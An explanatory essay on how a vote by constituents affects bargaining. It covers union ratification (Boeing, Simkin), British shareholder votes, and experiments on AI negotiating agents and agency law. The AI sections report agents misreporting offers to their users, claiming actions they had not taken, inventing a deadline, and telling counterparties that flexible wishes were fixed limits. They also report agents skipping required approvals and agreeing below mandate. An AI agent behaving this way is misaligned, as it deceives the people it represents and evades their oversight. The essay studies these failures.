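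Boeing also won approval with an offer that, according to an executive, was worth no more than its earlier ones, as Rivas (2025) reported in *Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract*. In October the company had offered stock and a $1,000 bonus in the fourth year, and in November it replaced these with cash up front. By then it was hiring permanent replacements for strikers. It guaranteed strikers their jobs if they approved this offer, and said it could not promise the same later. Some members probably preferred the cash, while others may have voted yes because refusing had become a greater risk to their jobs.

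Boeing seems to have been better able to withstand this strike than the one in Seattle. Only a tenth as many workers walked out, and the company kept some production going with other employees, contractors and replacements. The votes also put less pressure on Boeing. After the October result, it pointed out that its offer had fallen just a few votes short, and a company that needs only a few more votes has little reason to offer a large raise.

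### What usually follows a rejection

The strikes in Seattle and St. Louis made the news because they were long and the employer was famous. William Simkin, who directed the US government's mediation service, collected a much broader sample in the 1960s. *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin 1967) reports that over two years, union members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 1,937 disputes, about 13 percent of the cases in which a federal mediator had joined the talks. The rate for all negotiations was certainly lower, since mediators attended the difficult ones.

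Simkin then asked the mediators how the final contract differed from the one members first rejected. They answered for 1,543 disputes, including 600 that involved a strike.

| Final contract compared with the rejected one | All rejections | Rejections with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 14% | 12% |
| rearranged at no extra cost | 19% | 18% |
| up to one cent an hour more per year | 14% | 13% |
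| at least one cent an hour more per year | 53% | 57% |

About half of the rejections therefore led to noticeably more money for union members. Simkin thought the true share was closer to 50 percent than 53, because mediators had probably included around 100 cases in which union leaders never really agreed to the rejected terms. The mediators also had to estimate the value of many benefits, so the categories are approximate.

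In 62 percent of the disputes with a rejection, there was no strike, so any improvement required little from members beyond more meetings and another ballot. Strikes made the result much less favourable. In 43 percent of the strike cases, workers lost an average of 19 extra days and gained almost nothing. In the rest, they lost an average of about three weeks.

Even at 1967 prices, an extra cent an hour would not have paid for a strike of that length. Suppose a worker earned $3 an hour and the strike took three weeks, or 120 hours, of work, for a loss of $360. If each annual raise in a three-year contract is one cent an hour larger, the worker gains $20 in the first year, $40 in the second and $60 in the third, for a total of $120. The improvement would have to be three times as large for the worker to break even.

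Even when the second offer is better, the vote may have achieved less than the improvement suggests. Mediators told Simkin that fear of a rejection sometimes led employers to "hold something back". Suppose an employer would offer 55 units to a union whose leaders can settle alone. If the members have to vote, the employer may offer 52 first and hold back 3. When the members refuse 52 and accept 55, they seem to have gained 3 units, but they would have got 55 without a vote. This may have happened in Seattle too, although it would have been odd for a company that badly needed to avoid a strike to hold back 13 percentage points in raises.

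Some negotiators actually used Putnam's trial agreement. Simkin describes rare cases in which union leaders and managers secretly designed a settlement for members to reject, so that serious bargaining could then begin. He considered this dangerous because it encouraged more rejections later. The mediators judged a quarter of all rejections to be tactical, often the work of a faction that opposed the union's negotiators.

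These figures are almost sixty years old and come from a time of rising prices and plentiful jobs, when workers could easily refuse a mediocre contract. There seems to be no comparable recent count. The figures suggest that the outcomes in Seattle and St. Louis were both fairly ordinary, except in scale.

### British shareholders who never said no

Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, found that a buying company's shareholders did better when a deal needed their approval. This was so even though shareholders approved all 332 deals that came to a mandatory vote in the sample of British acquisitions from 1992 to 2010. Because these shareholders are on the buying side, the worst terms they would accept in effect set a maximum price.

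In the United States, managers can often avoid a vote by changing how they pay for an acquisition, so the deals that reach a vote may be the good ones. British managers had less choice. A listed company needed its shareholders' approval if the business it was buying exceeded 25 percent of its own size on any of four measures: assets, profits, capital, or the purchase price compared with the buyer's market value. Deals just above 25 percent should otherwise resemble deals just below it, so if results suddenly improve at that threshold, the vote is the most likely reason.

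Becht and colleagues measured the change in the buyer's share price over the three days around each deal's announcement, minus the movement of the market. The average gain was 2.5 percent when shareholders had to vote and 0.8 percent when they didn't. Larger acquisitions might differ in other ways, so it is more useful to compare deals priced between 15 and 35 percent of the buyer's market value. Among those, the gains were 3 percent with a vote and 0.8 percent without. Returns were also higher with a vote in a stricter test of 174 deals, which combined all four measures and checked for a jump in returns at the threshold for requiring a vote.

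Shareholders gained a total of $13.6 billion from the deals they voted on and lost $3 billion on those they didn't. These totals are less informative than the comparison of deals near the voting threshold, because they combine deals of very different sizes.

The vote could have produced these gains by stopping bad acquisitions or by lowering the price of those that went ahead. If it mainly stopped bad acquisitions, there should be fewer deals just above the 25 percent threshold than just below it. Becht and colleagues found no such drop, and no sign that managers had reduced the size of deals to stay below the threshold. They concluded that mostly the same deals took place, but at lower prices.

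The direct evidence on prices is weaker. In deals for listed targets that were close to the threshold for requiring a vote, buyers paid on average 33 percent above the previous day's share price when they faced a vote and 53 percent when they didn't. But there were few such deals, and the difference was only marginally significant. Across all listed targets, the averages were 36 percent with a vote and 40 percent without, and the median was slightly higher with a vote.

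A shareholder vote could lower the price without giving buyers leverage over sellers. Managers may overpay because they are overconfident or want to run a bigger company, and fear of an embarrassing refusal may restrain them before they make an offer. The seller may also accept less because it knows that the buyer's shareholders won't approve more, which is the kind of leverage Schelling had in mind. Becht and colleagues think both may be at work, but their data can't separate them, and the difference may not matter to a principal who only wants a good price.

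The insurer Prudential's attempt to buy the Asian life-insurance business of its American rival AIG in 2010 illustrates the ceiling. Prudential's shares fell 22 percent relative to the market within two days of the announcement. Advisers to large investors recommended voting against the deal, and after a hedge fund publicly objected, Prudential's chief executive asked for a lower price. AIG refused and the deal collapsed. The shares then recovered almost completely, so investors apparently preferred no deal to the one on offer. But their resistance won no discount, because AIG was unwilling to accept the lower price.

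A ceiling is also of little use when the seller has another buyer. Buyers announced and then withdrew 20 British deals that would have needed a vote, and they lost 16 of them to a rival bidder. In 14 of those 16, the British rule didn't require the winner to ask its shareholders. The losing bidders' shareholders may still have been better off, since the winners may have overpaid.

### When the buyer already has control

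A shareholder vote works differently when a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. Suppose a parent company owns 60 percent of a subsidiary and wants the rest. It could win an ordinary vote by itself, and the directors who negotiate for the other shareholders may owe it their seats. Some of these deals therefore require approval from a "majority of the minority", meaning the holders of more than half the shares the parent doesn't own.

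If the directors would accept $20 a share but these investors won't sell for less than $25, the parent has to pay $25 or give up. The final-offer calculation suggests that requiring their approval should be especially valuable here, because the negotiators are likely to concede easily. But a single fund with slightly more than 20 percent of the company could block the deal and hold out for more. The British results don't show how often a vote raises the price or lets one fund block a deal, because they come from votes by the buyer's shareholders.

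### What the successful refusals had in common

The other side can learn from a rejection only if the voters understood the deal. British shareholders received a detailed document about each deal, and large investors could also consult professional advisers. Union members sometimes had less help. Simkin's mediators thought the time between agreement and vote had influenced 177 of the rejections. In some cases, members voted before they had time to understand the terms. An employer can't easily tell from such a rejection what a better offer would need to contain.

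The other side must also believe that voters could refuse a deal, even if they never do. Returning to the British data, Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019) explain that boards and their bankers usually know well in advance how shareholders will vote. Managers can then adjust the price before shareholders have to refuse it. In Seattle, by contrast, even the union's president misjudged the members, and both sides learned the least the members would accept through a 53-day strike.

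Finally, the other side must be able to offer more and have a reason to do so. Boeing raised its wage offer to Seattle machinists by 13 percentage points when a long strike threatened its main business. Members in St. Louis showed they were willing to say no by rejecting four offers, but Boeing could hire replacements and barely changed its total offer.

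## Whether human approval helps a side represented by an AI agent

Boeing's machinists could read their contract, discuss it and overrule the people who had negotiated it. Someone who bargains through an AI agent may have the same right to reject a deal, but often has to rely on the agent's account of the talks. In the most direct test so far, agents won better terms when a user could advise them and reject a deal they had accepted, but nearly all of the gain seems to have come from the advice.

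### The same negotiation with and without a user

Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations between pairs of AI agents. Half of the negotiations had a user on one side, and the other half had no user. They used seven bargaining games and eight language models from four developers. Both agents in a negotiation ran on the same model, so neither side had the more capable negotiator. The model GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the user.

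An agent without a user received a written description of what its side wanted, while an agent with a user had to ask its user. The user could advise throughout and vote on the deal, but could not see what the two agents wrote to each other. On average, having a user raised a side's payout by 13.7 percent.

| Game | What the two sides settle | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | the price of one item | +35.8% |
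| Ultimatum | how to split $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | an engineer's hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | the price of a used bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | the price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | who gets which food, water and firewood | +1.0% |
| Deal or No Deal | who gets which books, hats and balls | −0.7% |

The last two figures are small enough to be due to chance. Each percentage is the gain divided by the highest average payout that either side got in that game. Suppose a car sells for $12,500. The seller's payout is the whole price, and the buyer's is the $2,500 saved from the $15,000 asking price. A price change of $175 counts as 1.4 percent for either side, although it is 7 percent of the buyer's payout. In the Ultimatum game, if the agents would otherwise have split the $100 evenly, a 25.9 percent gain means the side with a user got about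 $67.

The two games without a gain involve several kinds of goods that the players value differently. In Deal or No Deal, the players divide three books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 3 points to the first player and 1 to the second, while each of the other items is worth 1 point to the first player and 2 to the second. If the first player takes both hats and the second takes the rest, they get 6 and 8 points. If each takes about half of everything, they get about 5 each. Finding the right trade therefore matters more than bargaining hard. Once the first player has the hats, also demanding the ball gains 1 point and takes 2 from the other player.

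Seven of the eight models gained between 9.6 and 19.0 percent on average. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 5, gained only 1.7 percent, which could be chance, and lost 22.9 percent in the Service Contract game. In that game, the engineer gains nothing below $100 an hour and the manager gains nothing above $105, so they have only $5 to bargain over, and an agent that pushes harder may easily end up without a deal.

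### Harder bargaining

Agents with a user opened with offers about 0.3 standard deviations more ambitious and then conceded in smaller steps. They also held out longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. The opening offer seems to have mattered most, since its correlation with the payout was typically 0.39 within a model, compared with 0.18 for the size of the concessions.

The change closest to Schelling's argument was in how agents described their limits. Pan and colleagues found that an agent presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in 2.9 percent of negotiations without a user and 17.4 percent of those with one. In one case, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

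These claims hardly helped. Their correlation with payouts was 0.08, so they accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in payouts. The other agent couldn't check them, and, as in diplomacy, it's easy to ignore a limit that anyone can claim to have.

### Advice and the power to refuse

The same user gave advice and voted on the deal, so the 13.7 percent gain cannot be attributed to approval alone. Pan and colleagues therefore also tested users who did less, some across every game and model and others in a follow-up with four models and a narrower set of games.

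| What the user does | Gain in the main experiment | Gain in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| advises throughout and votes on the deal | 13.7% | 24.0% |
| advises throughout but has no vote | not tested | 22.5% |
| advises at the start, then approves everything | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| states its preferences, then approves everything | −0.3% | 0.9% |

The user in the last row is a rubber stamp. It first passes on a plain copy of its preferences, then answers later questions with "I'll leave it to you" and approves every deal. Its side did no better than a side with no user, so an approval step that never leads to a refusal gained the side nothing. The user who advised only at the start also approved every deal, but its side kept between half and about three quarters of the full gain.

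Removing the vote but keeping the advice lowered the gain only from 24.0 to 22.5 percent. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be zero or as much as about 3 points.

The advice was often a bargaining plan. In one CaSiNo negotiation, the user told its agent to open by asking for all the firewood and two of the three packages of food, and to concede water first. The agent in effect had a second AI strategist. Even GPT-5.6 Terra, a capable negotiator, gained 9.6 percent with another copy of itself as the user. But the gain depended heavily on which model played the user. In the Ultimatum game, Terra gained 20.8 percent with itself as the user and 5.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. A human who bargains less well than these models might help less, or might help more by knowing things about their own needs that they never wrote down.

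The experiment's design also made the user's veto unlikely to matter. The user was instructed not to treat a target as a minimum, and in most of the games, ending without a deal was worth nothing. Such a user should approve almost any offer. With a floor that low, requiring the user's vote makes no difference in the earlier final-offer calculation.

A user with a low floor can still gain by holding out, as in Humphreys's model. In a run with users on both sides, one user refused a CaSiNo deal worth 16 points and told its agent to ask for 18, although no deal was worth only 5. The agents had used just 4 of their 40 turns, so they had plenty of time for another offer. The refusal was odd, however, because the model had just concluded in its private reasoning that it should consent.

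The other side had little reason to expect a refusal. Its standing instructions did not mention the opposing user's vote, and Schelling's argument works only if the other side knows about the constraint. According to the agents' instructions, the user voted only on offers that their own agent accepted. If the other side accepted an offer from the user's agent, that offer already counted as authorised.

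Even without a formal vote, an agent could ask its user about an offer before accepting it. The agent in the CaSiNo negotiation did this, and the vote a moment later only repeated the user's answer. Users in the follow-up may therefore still have had much of their say over offers, even though the formal vote was removed.

Every experiment that gave the user a real veto also let the user advise the agent. None tested the leverage of a busy principal who offers no guidance but rejects bad deals, though such a principal would be the closest match to the ratifiers in Putnam's theory.

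### What agents told their users

A user who relies on the agent's report may approve a deal that differs from the one actually offered. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled their users at least once in 14.3 percent of the negotiations that involved a user. Most of these agents misreported an offer or left out an important alternative. Some claimed to have done things they hadn't done, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

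The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false statements about earlier offers, rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. Longer negotiations explain about a third of that increase. Another language model identified all these cases, and it agreed well, though not perfectly, with a researcher who checked 20 negotiations by hand.

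Misleading statements did not raise an agent's payout. They also didn't require useful input from the user, since agents misled even the passive user in 8.6 percent of negotiations. The harder bargaining and the misconduct therefore look like separate effects of having a user, so a principal might be able to get the harder bargaining without the misconduct.

Requiring approval seems to have caused some of the misreporting. When the researchers removed the final vote, the share of agents that misled their users fell from 13.4 to 4.3 percent, presumably because agents had fewer occasions to describe a deal. But the vote also gives the user a chance to catch a false report. In one negotiation, an agent told its user that an offer included two hats and a ball, when it included only the hats. The request for approval listed the exact terms, and the user refused because the ball was missing.

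The exact terms don't show whether a better deal was available. In another negotiation, a user told its agent to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side insisted. The agent accepted $43 straight away, then reported that the other side had "held firm". The user saw accurate terms and approved them. Only the history of the talks would have shown that the agent had never offered $42.

When users could read the messages between the agents, the misreporting rate was 13.9 percent, about the same as before. This access evidently doesn't make agents more careful, although it may help a user who reads the messages.

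### People who negotiate for others

Human negotiators also change their behaviour when the people they represent will judge the result. Richard Klimoski and Ronald Ash published an experiment on this in 1974. In *Groups and solos in context* (1997), O'Connor again found that people who negotiate alone become more competitive when they are accountable to constituents. Team members shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the outcome.

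Competitive behaviour doesn't reliably bring better terms. Orly Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt called accountability "a two-edged sword" in the title of their 1984 study. When representatives didn't expect to cooperate later, accountability made them more contentious and left the two sides worse off together, but it improved the joint result when they did. The AI experiments partly fit this pattern. Agents with a user bargained harder, which helped their side when the two sides were only dividing a sum of money, but not when they needed to find a good trade.

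The likely causes differ. A union official who faces a vote may want to look tough because members can replace officials who don't. An AI agent has no such career to protect, and Pan and colleagues do not establish why a user's presence changes its behaviour. In their study, the presence of a passive user, the closest equivalent to a constituent who only watches, made agents less honest but did not improve the outcome for the user's side.

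O'Connor's finding about teams suggests another risk. When an agent bargains and a human approves, each may rely on the other to check the deal. The agent can treat the user's consent as proof that the deal is good, while the user assumes that the agent wouldn't have brought back a bad one.

### When people review the AI's moves

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 243 people, found more benefit in letting an AI act alone. Participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the chips, so the right trades could make everyone richer. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change or ignore, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking. Players decided each turn whether to use the help.

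Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved 53.7 percent of the possible gains. Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more than this, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Players with a coach changed their offers after only 31 percent of its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96 percent of the time, even against the coach's advice.

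The trades don't entirely support this explanation. Accepted offers from the adviser, including those that players edited, created almost as much value per trade as the delegate's (3.20 versus 3.29), and there were nearly as many of them. The larger difference was in offers that people wrote without help, which created 3.11 per trade in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. Other players may have learned to trade better from the delegate's bolder offers. Skilled players may also have been more likely to do without a delegate.

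Time pressure also made human review harder. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond, which left less time to consider an adviser's suggestion. A delegate could act as soon as it had an answer.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about bargaining leverage, because its main measure was the total gain of all three players. If a ratification requirement moves 10 of 100 units from X to Y, the total is still 100, and a study of total gains would find no effect. The estimated benefit of delegate access for individual players was small and could be due to chance. In delegate games, players who made all their own proposals did slightly better on average than those who used the AI for proposals.

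Participants nevertheless wanted to stay in control. When asked which kind of help they would choose again, 44 percent chose the adviser and 19 percent the delegate. They used AI for about half of their offers but for just over a quarter of their decisions to accept or decline. People may therefore insist on approving deals whether or not doing so improves the terms.

Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the agent's action goes ahead unless the user objects within a set time. Such a rule counts silence as approval, so an inattentive user would approve nearly every action without reviewing it.

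### A discount for being seen as AI

Having an AI negotiate may change what people on the other side will offer. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied this with 2,234 participants in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, players tried to agree on how to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The points lost value every second and were worthless after two minutes. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but humans made every move.

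In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about £0.73 per round, roughly 18 percent less than the about £0.88 earned by players labeled as human. Part of the gap arose because players labeled as AI were in the final deal slightly less often, in 84 percent of rounds compared with 88 percent. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them.

The difference began with the first offer, when players labeled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" an average of 3.3 of the 12 points and the "AI" 2.4. Deals that all three players accepted also showed a gap, so including the AI player did not guarantee it equal terms.

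The instructions told some groups that AI players were independent agents, and told others that a player might have delegated decisions to an AI agent, so that a person stood to gain or lose. The penalty was £0.160 per round when the AI was described as independent and £0.148 when it might have been acting for a person. Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out a modest difference between the two, but knowing that an AI acted for a person clearly did not remove the penalty.

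Neither description gave that person a vote on the deal. The other side might show more respect to a human who can reject a poor offer, or it might apply the same discount and expect the human to approve. The penalty also reflects how people treat an apparent AI, and another AI agent might behave differently.

If the discount carries over to ordinary negotiations, it gives a principal more reason to want a floor. Suppose X would offer a human negotiator 50 of 100 units but offers an AI agent 18 percent less, or 41. If X knows about a floor of 45 and believes it, the floor raises the AI agent's offer by 4 units but doesn't change the human negotiator's offer, which is already above 45.

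### Deals that looked fair

A ratifier has to recognise a poor deal to refuse it. Project Deal, an office marketplace in which agents traded without asking their humans to sign off, suggests that this may be difficult. Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and belongings, but participants exchanged goods based on only one of them. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

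Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while in another version of the market Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Participants then saw the results of all four versions, without knowing what set them apart, and rated how fair the deals were. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

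Participants may still have cared about money. They were ranking whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone might sensibly prefer a set with worse prices but more appealing goods. The sums were also small, and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered. People might look more carefully at a deal for a car or a year's supplies.

Even so, a human who had to approve these deals would probably have let most of the weaker ones through. Whether approval would have helped depends on the seller's minimum price. A seller who wanted at least $50 for the bicycle would have refused $38 without knowing how good the agent was. A seller who wanted at least $30 would have approved either price and never learned of the $27 difference.

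A ratifier with poor judgement may also approve deals below their intended floor. Suppose Y's ratifier wants to refuse anything below 60 of 100 units, but can't tell a deal worth 50 from one worth 60. If X realises this, it can offer 50 and expect approval. Y then gets no more than it would have got from an even split without a ratifier.

The simulated users in the experiments by Pan and colleagues rarely had this problem, because they could calculate exactly what a deal was worth. A real person who skims a summary and finds the price reasonable may behave more like the passive user, whose approval brought no benefit.

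Instructions before the talks didn't clearly solve the problem in Project Deal. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from asking prices that were about $26 higher on average. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from the aggressive tone, and buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less. Setting a price in an agent's mandate may help more than telling it to be tough, although these sellers may have had more valuable items.

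Approval is better at catching mistakes the principal can recognise at a glance. One agent in Project Deal bought a snowboard identical to one its human already owned, and the human would probably have refused the purchase if asked. A low price is harder to spot because the principal needs another price to compare it with. A seller who knew the same buyer would pay $65 for the bicycle would have had a good reason to turn down $38.

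## Whether the other side believes an AI agent that must ask its human

A seller who would turn down $38 for a bicycle gets a better offer only if the buyer expects the refusal. Any AI agent can easily claim that its human must approve the deal, and the buyer can't tell from this whether the human reads the deals or even exists. Panama's negotiators could look up the two-thirds rule in the US Constitution, but an AI agent's instructions are usually private. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents that falsely presented flexible wishes as fixed limits gained almost nothing by it.

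The buyer has to believe that the agent can't close the deal alone and that the person behind it would refuse a low offer. A company can support the first belief by publishing its approval rules, or by using software that won't accept an offer until an employee confirms it. But that employee might confirm every offer, so the best evidence for the second belief is a record of refusals.

### What a record of approvals reveals

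Suppose X deals repeatedly with Y's agent and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Y's approval is real. A real approver would refuse 40 percent of low offers, and a rubber stamp would refuse none. X makes a low offer and Y approves it. Out of 100 approvers like Y, 50 would be real, and 30 of those would approve the offer. All 50 rubber stamps would approve it too. Since 30 of the 80 approvals would come from real approvers, the chance that Y's approval is real falls to 37.5 percent.

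A real approver would let five low offers in a row through with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 7.8 percent, while a rubber stamp would always let them through. If the two were equally likely at first, the probability that Y's approval is real after five approvals is 0.078 divided by 1.078, or about 7 percent.

Whether X should act on these odds depends on what a low offer is worth. Suppose a low offer leaves X with 60 of 100 units if Y approves and nothing if Y refuses, while Y is sure to approve a fair offer, which leaves X with 50.

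| Low offers approved so far | Odds that approval is real | Chance that Y refuses the next one | X's average from the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 48 |
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 51 |
| 2 | 26% | 11% | 53.6 |
| 3 | 18% | 7% | 55.7 |
| 4 | 11% | 5% | 57.2 |
| 5 | 7% | 3% | 58.3 |

If there is a 50 percent chance that approval is real, X does slightly better with the fair offer. A single approved low offer reverses this by pushing the chance below about 42 percent, the point at which X should switch to low offers. X may also use low offers to test Y. A low offer in the first deal loses X 2 units on average, but X makes up that loss by the third deal if it keeps making low offers until Y refuses one.

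Y's approver can reduce X's doubt by refusing a deal, since a rubber stamp would rarely do so. Refusing loses Y a deal worth 40 units. If later deals then bring 50 units instead of 40, Y needs four of them to break even. A company that buys from the same suppliers every month can recover that loss, but a person selling one bicycle can't. A lax principal might also refuse occasionally for show. If X thinks such a principal would refuse one low offer in ten, a single refusal raises the probability that approval is real to only 80 percent.

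Only an approver's responses to low offers show whether the approval requirement is real, because real approvers and rubber stamps both approve good offers. The British shareholders who approved every acquisition still seem to have restrained what managers paid. An approval rate of 100 percent may therefore mean that the approver accepts anything or that nobody dares to propose a bad deal. To tell the difference, the other side has to know which terms the approver refused. Most principals would rather keep that private, because a list of refusals also reveals a lot about the worst terms they would accept.

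### Revealing the rule and revealing the floor

An AI agent can help its side by saying that its human must approve the deal, but it does harm by revealing the least its human would accept. Revealing that minimum wins better terms only if it is higher than what the side would have got anyway.

In the earlier example, X knew only that the floor of Y's ratifiers was between 40 and 80 units, and X's best single offer was 70. If the floor is 45 and Y's agent reveals it, X offers 45 instead of 70, and Y loses 25 units. If the floor is 75, an offer of 70 would have failed, so revealing the floor saves the deal and gets Y 75.

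Y's agent should therefore keep quiet about a floor below 70 and reveal a higher one. X will work out that a silent agent has a floor of 70 or less, but its best offer is still 70, which is now certain to pass. No deal fails under this policy. On average, Y gets 71.25 units instead of 52.5, and X gets 28.75 instead of 22.5.

This only works if Y can prove a high floor, because otherwise every agent would claim one close to 80. It also requires an agent that can keep a low floor secret.

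### The price of one sentence

Many AI agents can't. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested how well language models represent a person in negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales. The benchmark has 252 situations from 18 such areas. Liu ran each with the other side using seven tactics in turn, which makes 1,764 scenarios.

The agent acts for a simulated principal whose mandate has two thresholds. For example, a seller's agent may accept $500 or more on its own, must ask about offers between $425 and $500, and must refuse anything lower. When asked, the principal approves any offer that meets the current limit. The principal tightens that limit on the third turn in 30 percent of scenarios. In 10 percent of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

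The counterparty follows a script. It concedes part of the remaining gap each time the agent rejects its offer, up to a ceiling that the agent can't see, and accepts any proposal within that ceiling. Evidence such as a receipt can raise the ceiling. But if the agent states its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and doesn't go any higher.

Liu first tried the benchmark on a simple rule-based agent that keeps its principal's secrets. It reached a deal in 82 percent of scenarios. Its average share of the surplus was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get. Liu then added one sentence stating the limit and left the strategy otherwise unchanged. The share fell to 0.00 and the deal rate to 60 percent. Some of the lost deals may have failed because the counterparty held to the old limit after the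 principal tightened it.

The fall to exactly zero follows from the script, so it shows the worst case rather than what a typical counterparty would take. Liu notes that today's AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know. On the other hand, the benchmark doesn't count limits that an agent reveals by paraphrasing them or through the pattern of its concessions.

Liu also added such a sentence to the first message of two language models. One model's share of the surplus fell by 0.30 and the other's by 0.32, counting only negotiations that ended in agreement both with and without the sentence and in which the model hadn't already revealed the limit on its own. Neither model had bargained nearly as well as the rule-based agent, so both had a smaller share to lose.

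Left to themselves, the 17 open-weight models that Liu tested differed enormously.

| What the agent did | Lowest rate among 17 models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| stated the principal's limit | 2% of negotiations | 80% of negotiations |
| skipped a required approval | 2% of negotiations | 23% of negotiations |
| agreed to terms below the limit | 1% of negotiations | 26% of negotiations |
| breached at least one duty in reaching a deal | 18% of agreements | 96% of agreements |

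The second row covers agents that closed a deal or shared a protected document without asking first. The duties in the last row are to stay above the principal's limit, act within the authority granted and keep confidences. Across all models, 48 percent of the 13,755 agreements involved a breach of at least one of these duties.

All but one of the models revealed their client's limit more often than they broke it. In one dispute over a broadband bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned that its client could agree to $145, and the deal closed at that amount. A final approval step is little help against this kind of mistake, because $145 was within the limit and the client had no obvious reason to refuse it.

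These results come from models with at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned their reasoning off or kept it low. The strongest commercial models may well do better, but size alone doesn't seem to guarantee better results. Liu found no significant trend with size in the two model families that allowed a comparison.

### An instruction and a lock

The skipped approvals are a problem for leverage as well as obedience. If only an instruction tells an agent to ask first, and the other side knows that such agents ignore it one time in five, the other side has a reason to keep pushing the agent to close the deal.

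A software lock is harder to get past. Liu tested a guard on one model that blocks binding steps unless the principal has approved them. It removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did nothing about disclosures, because it doesn't inspect what the agent writes. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue more broadly that ordinary software engineering, especially separating the program that makes a request from the server that carries it out, can constrain AI agents in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's discipline of human ones. An agent can't accept an offer if it has no access to the function that does so, whereas a diplomat can still sign against orders.

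The other side also has to be able to verify that the agent can't accept without its human's approval. An agent that goes silent for two hours and returns with that approval may have waited without asking anyone. The requirement would be more convincing if both sides used a platform on which an acceptance counts only when it comes from the human's own account. Even that wouldn't prove that the human decided, because another person or a program could be using the account. A seller can't infer from the AP2 payment standard alone that a person will decide, because the standard also allows an agent to close a deal on its own within a mandate.

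### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

The other side has less reason to care about an approval rule if it can enforce a deal that the agent made in breach of that rule. Suppose a company tells its suppliers that its purchasing agent handles all orders, but privately requires an employee to approve any above $10,000. The agent agrees to a $15,000 order without asking.

If the agent were human, American courts would distinguish its actual authority from its apparent authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often consult, defines both. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to act. The purchasing agent was told to ask first, so it has no actual authority to accept this order. But it has apparent authority if the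 supplier reasonably believes that it may accept the order and that belief comes from something the company said or did. Because the company told its suppliers that the agent handles all orders, the company probably has to honour the deal.

If the supplier had known about the $10,000 rule, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent could accept the order alone. Telling the supplier therefore gives the company legal protection that a secret rule would not, and by Schelling's argument, leverage also depends on the supplier knowing about the rule.

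A company that adds an approval rule later has to tell its existing partners. According to the American Law Institute, an agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority, and ends only when the other side can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority. Even if the supplier doesn't know that the agent represents anyone, the company can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than it would normally seem to have.

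However, the other side can't rely on an agent's word about its own authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, explains that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. The principal must have caused the other side to believe the agent had authority, and the other side must have been justified in relying on that belief. An AI agent that wrongly says it can close deals wouldn't bind its principal by that statement alone. But a principal who connects the agent to a marketplace and lets it send acceptances may have caused the belief.

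Courts don't always find the belief reasonable. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline business, which wanted to enforce a waiver that a third party had signed on behalf of the child's parent. The court examined the Restatement and refused to hold, on the evidence so far, that the business was entitled to rely on the signer's apparent authority.

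These rules may not apply to AI agents. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the Restatement. DeMott argues that an AI agent is legally a tool of the person who uses it, not an agent, because agency is a relationship between two persons. She still thinks apparent authority could help establish who is liable when someone presents such a tool to others.

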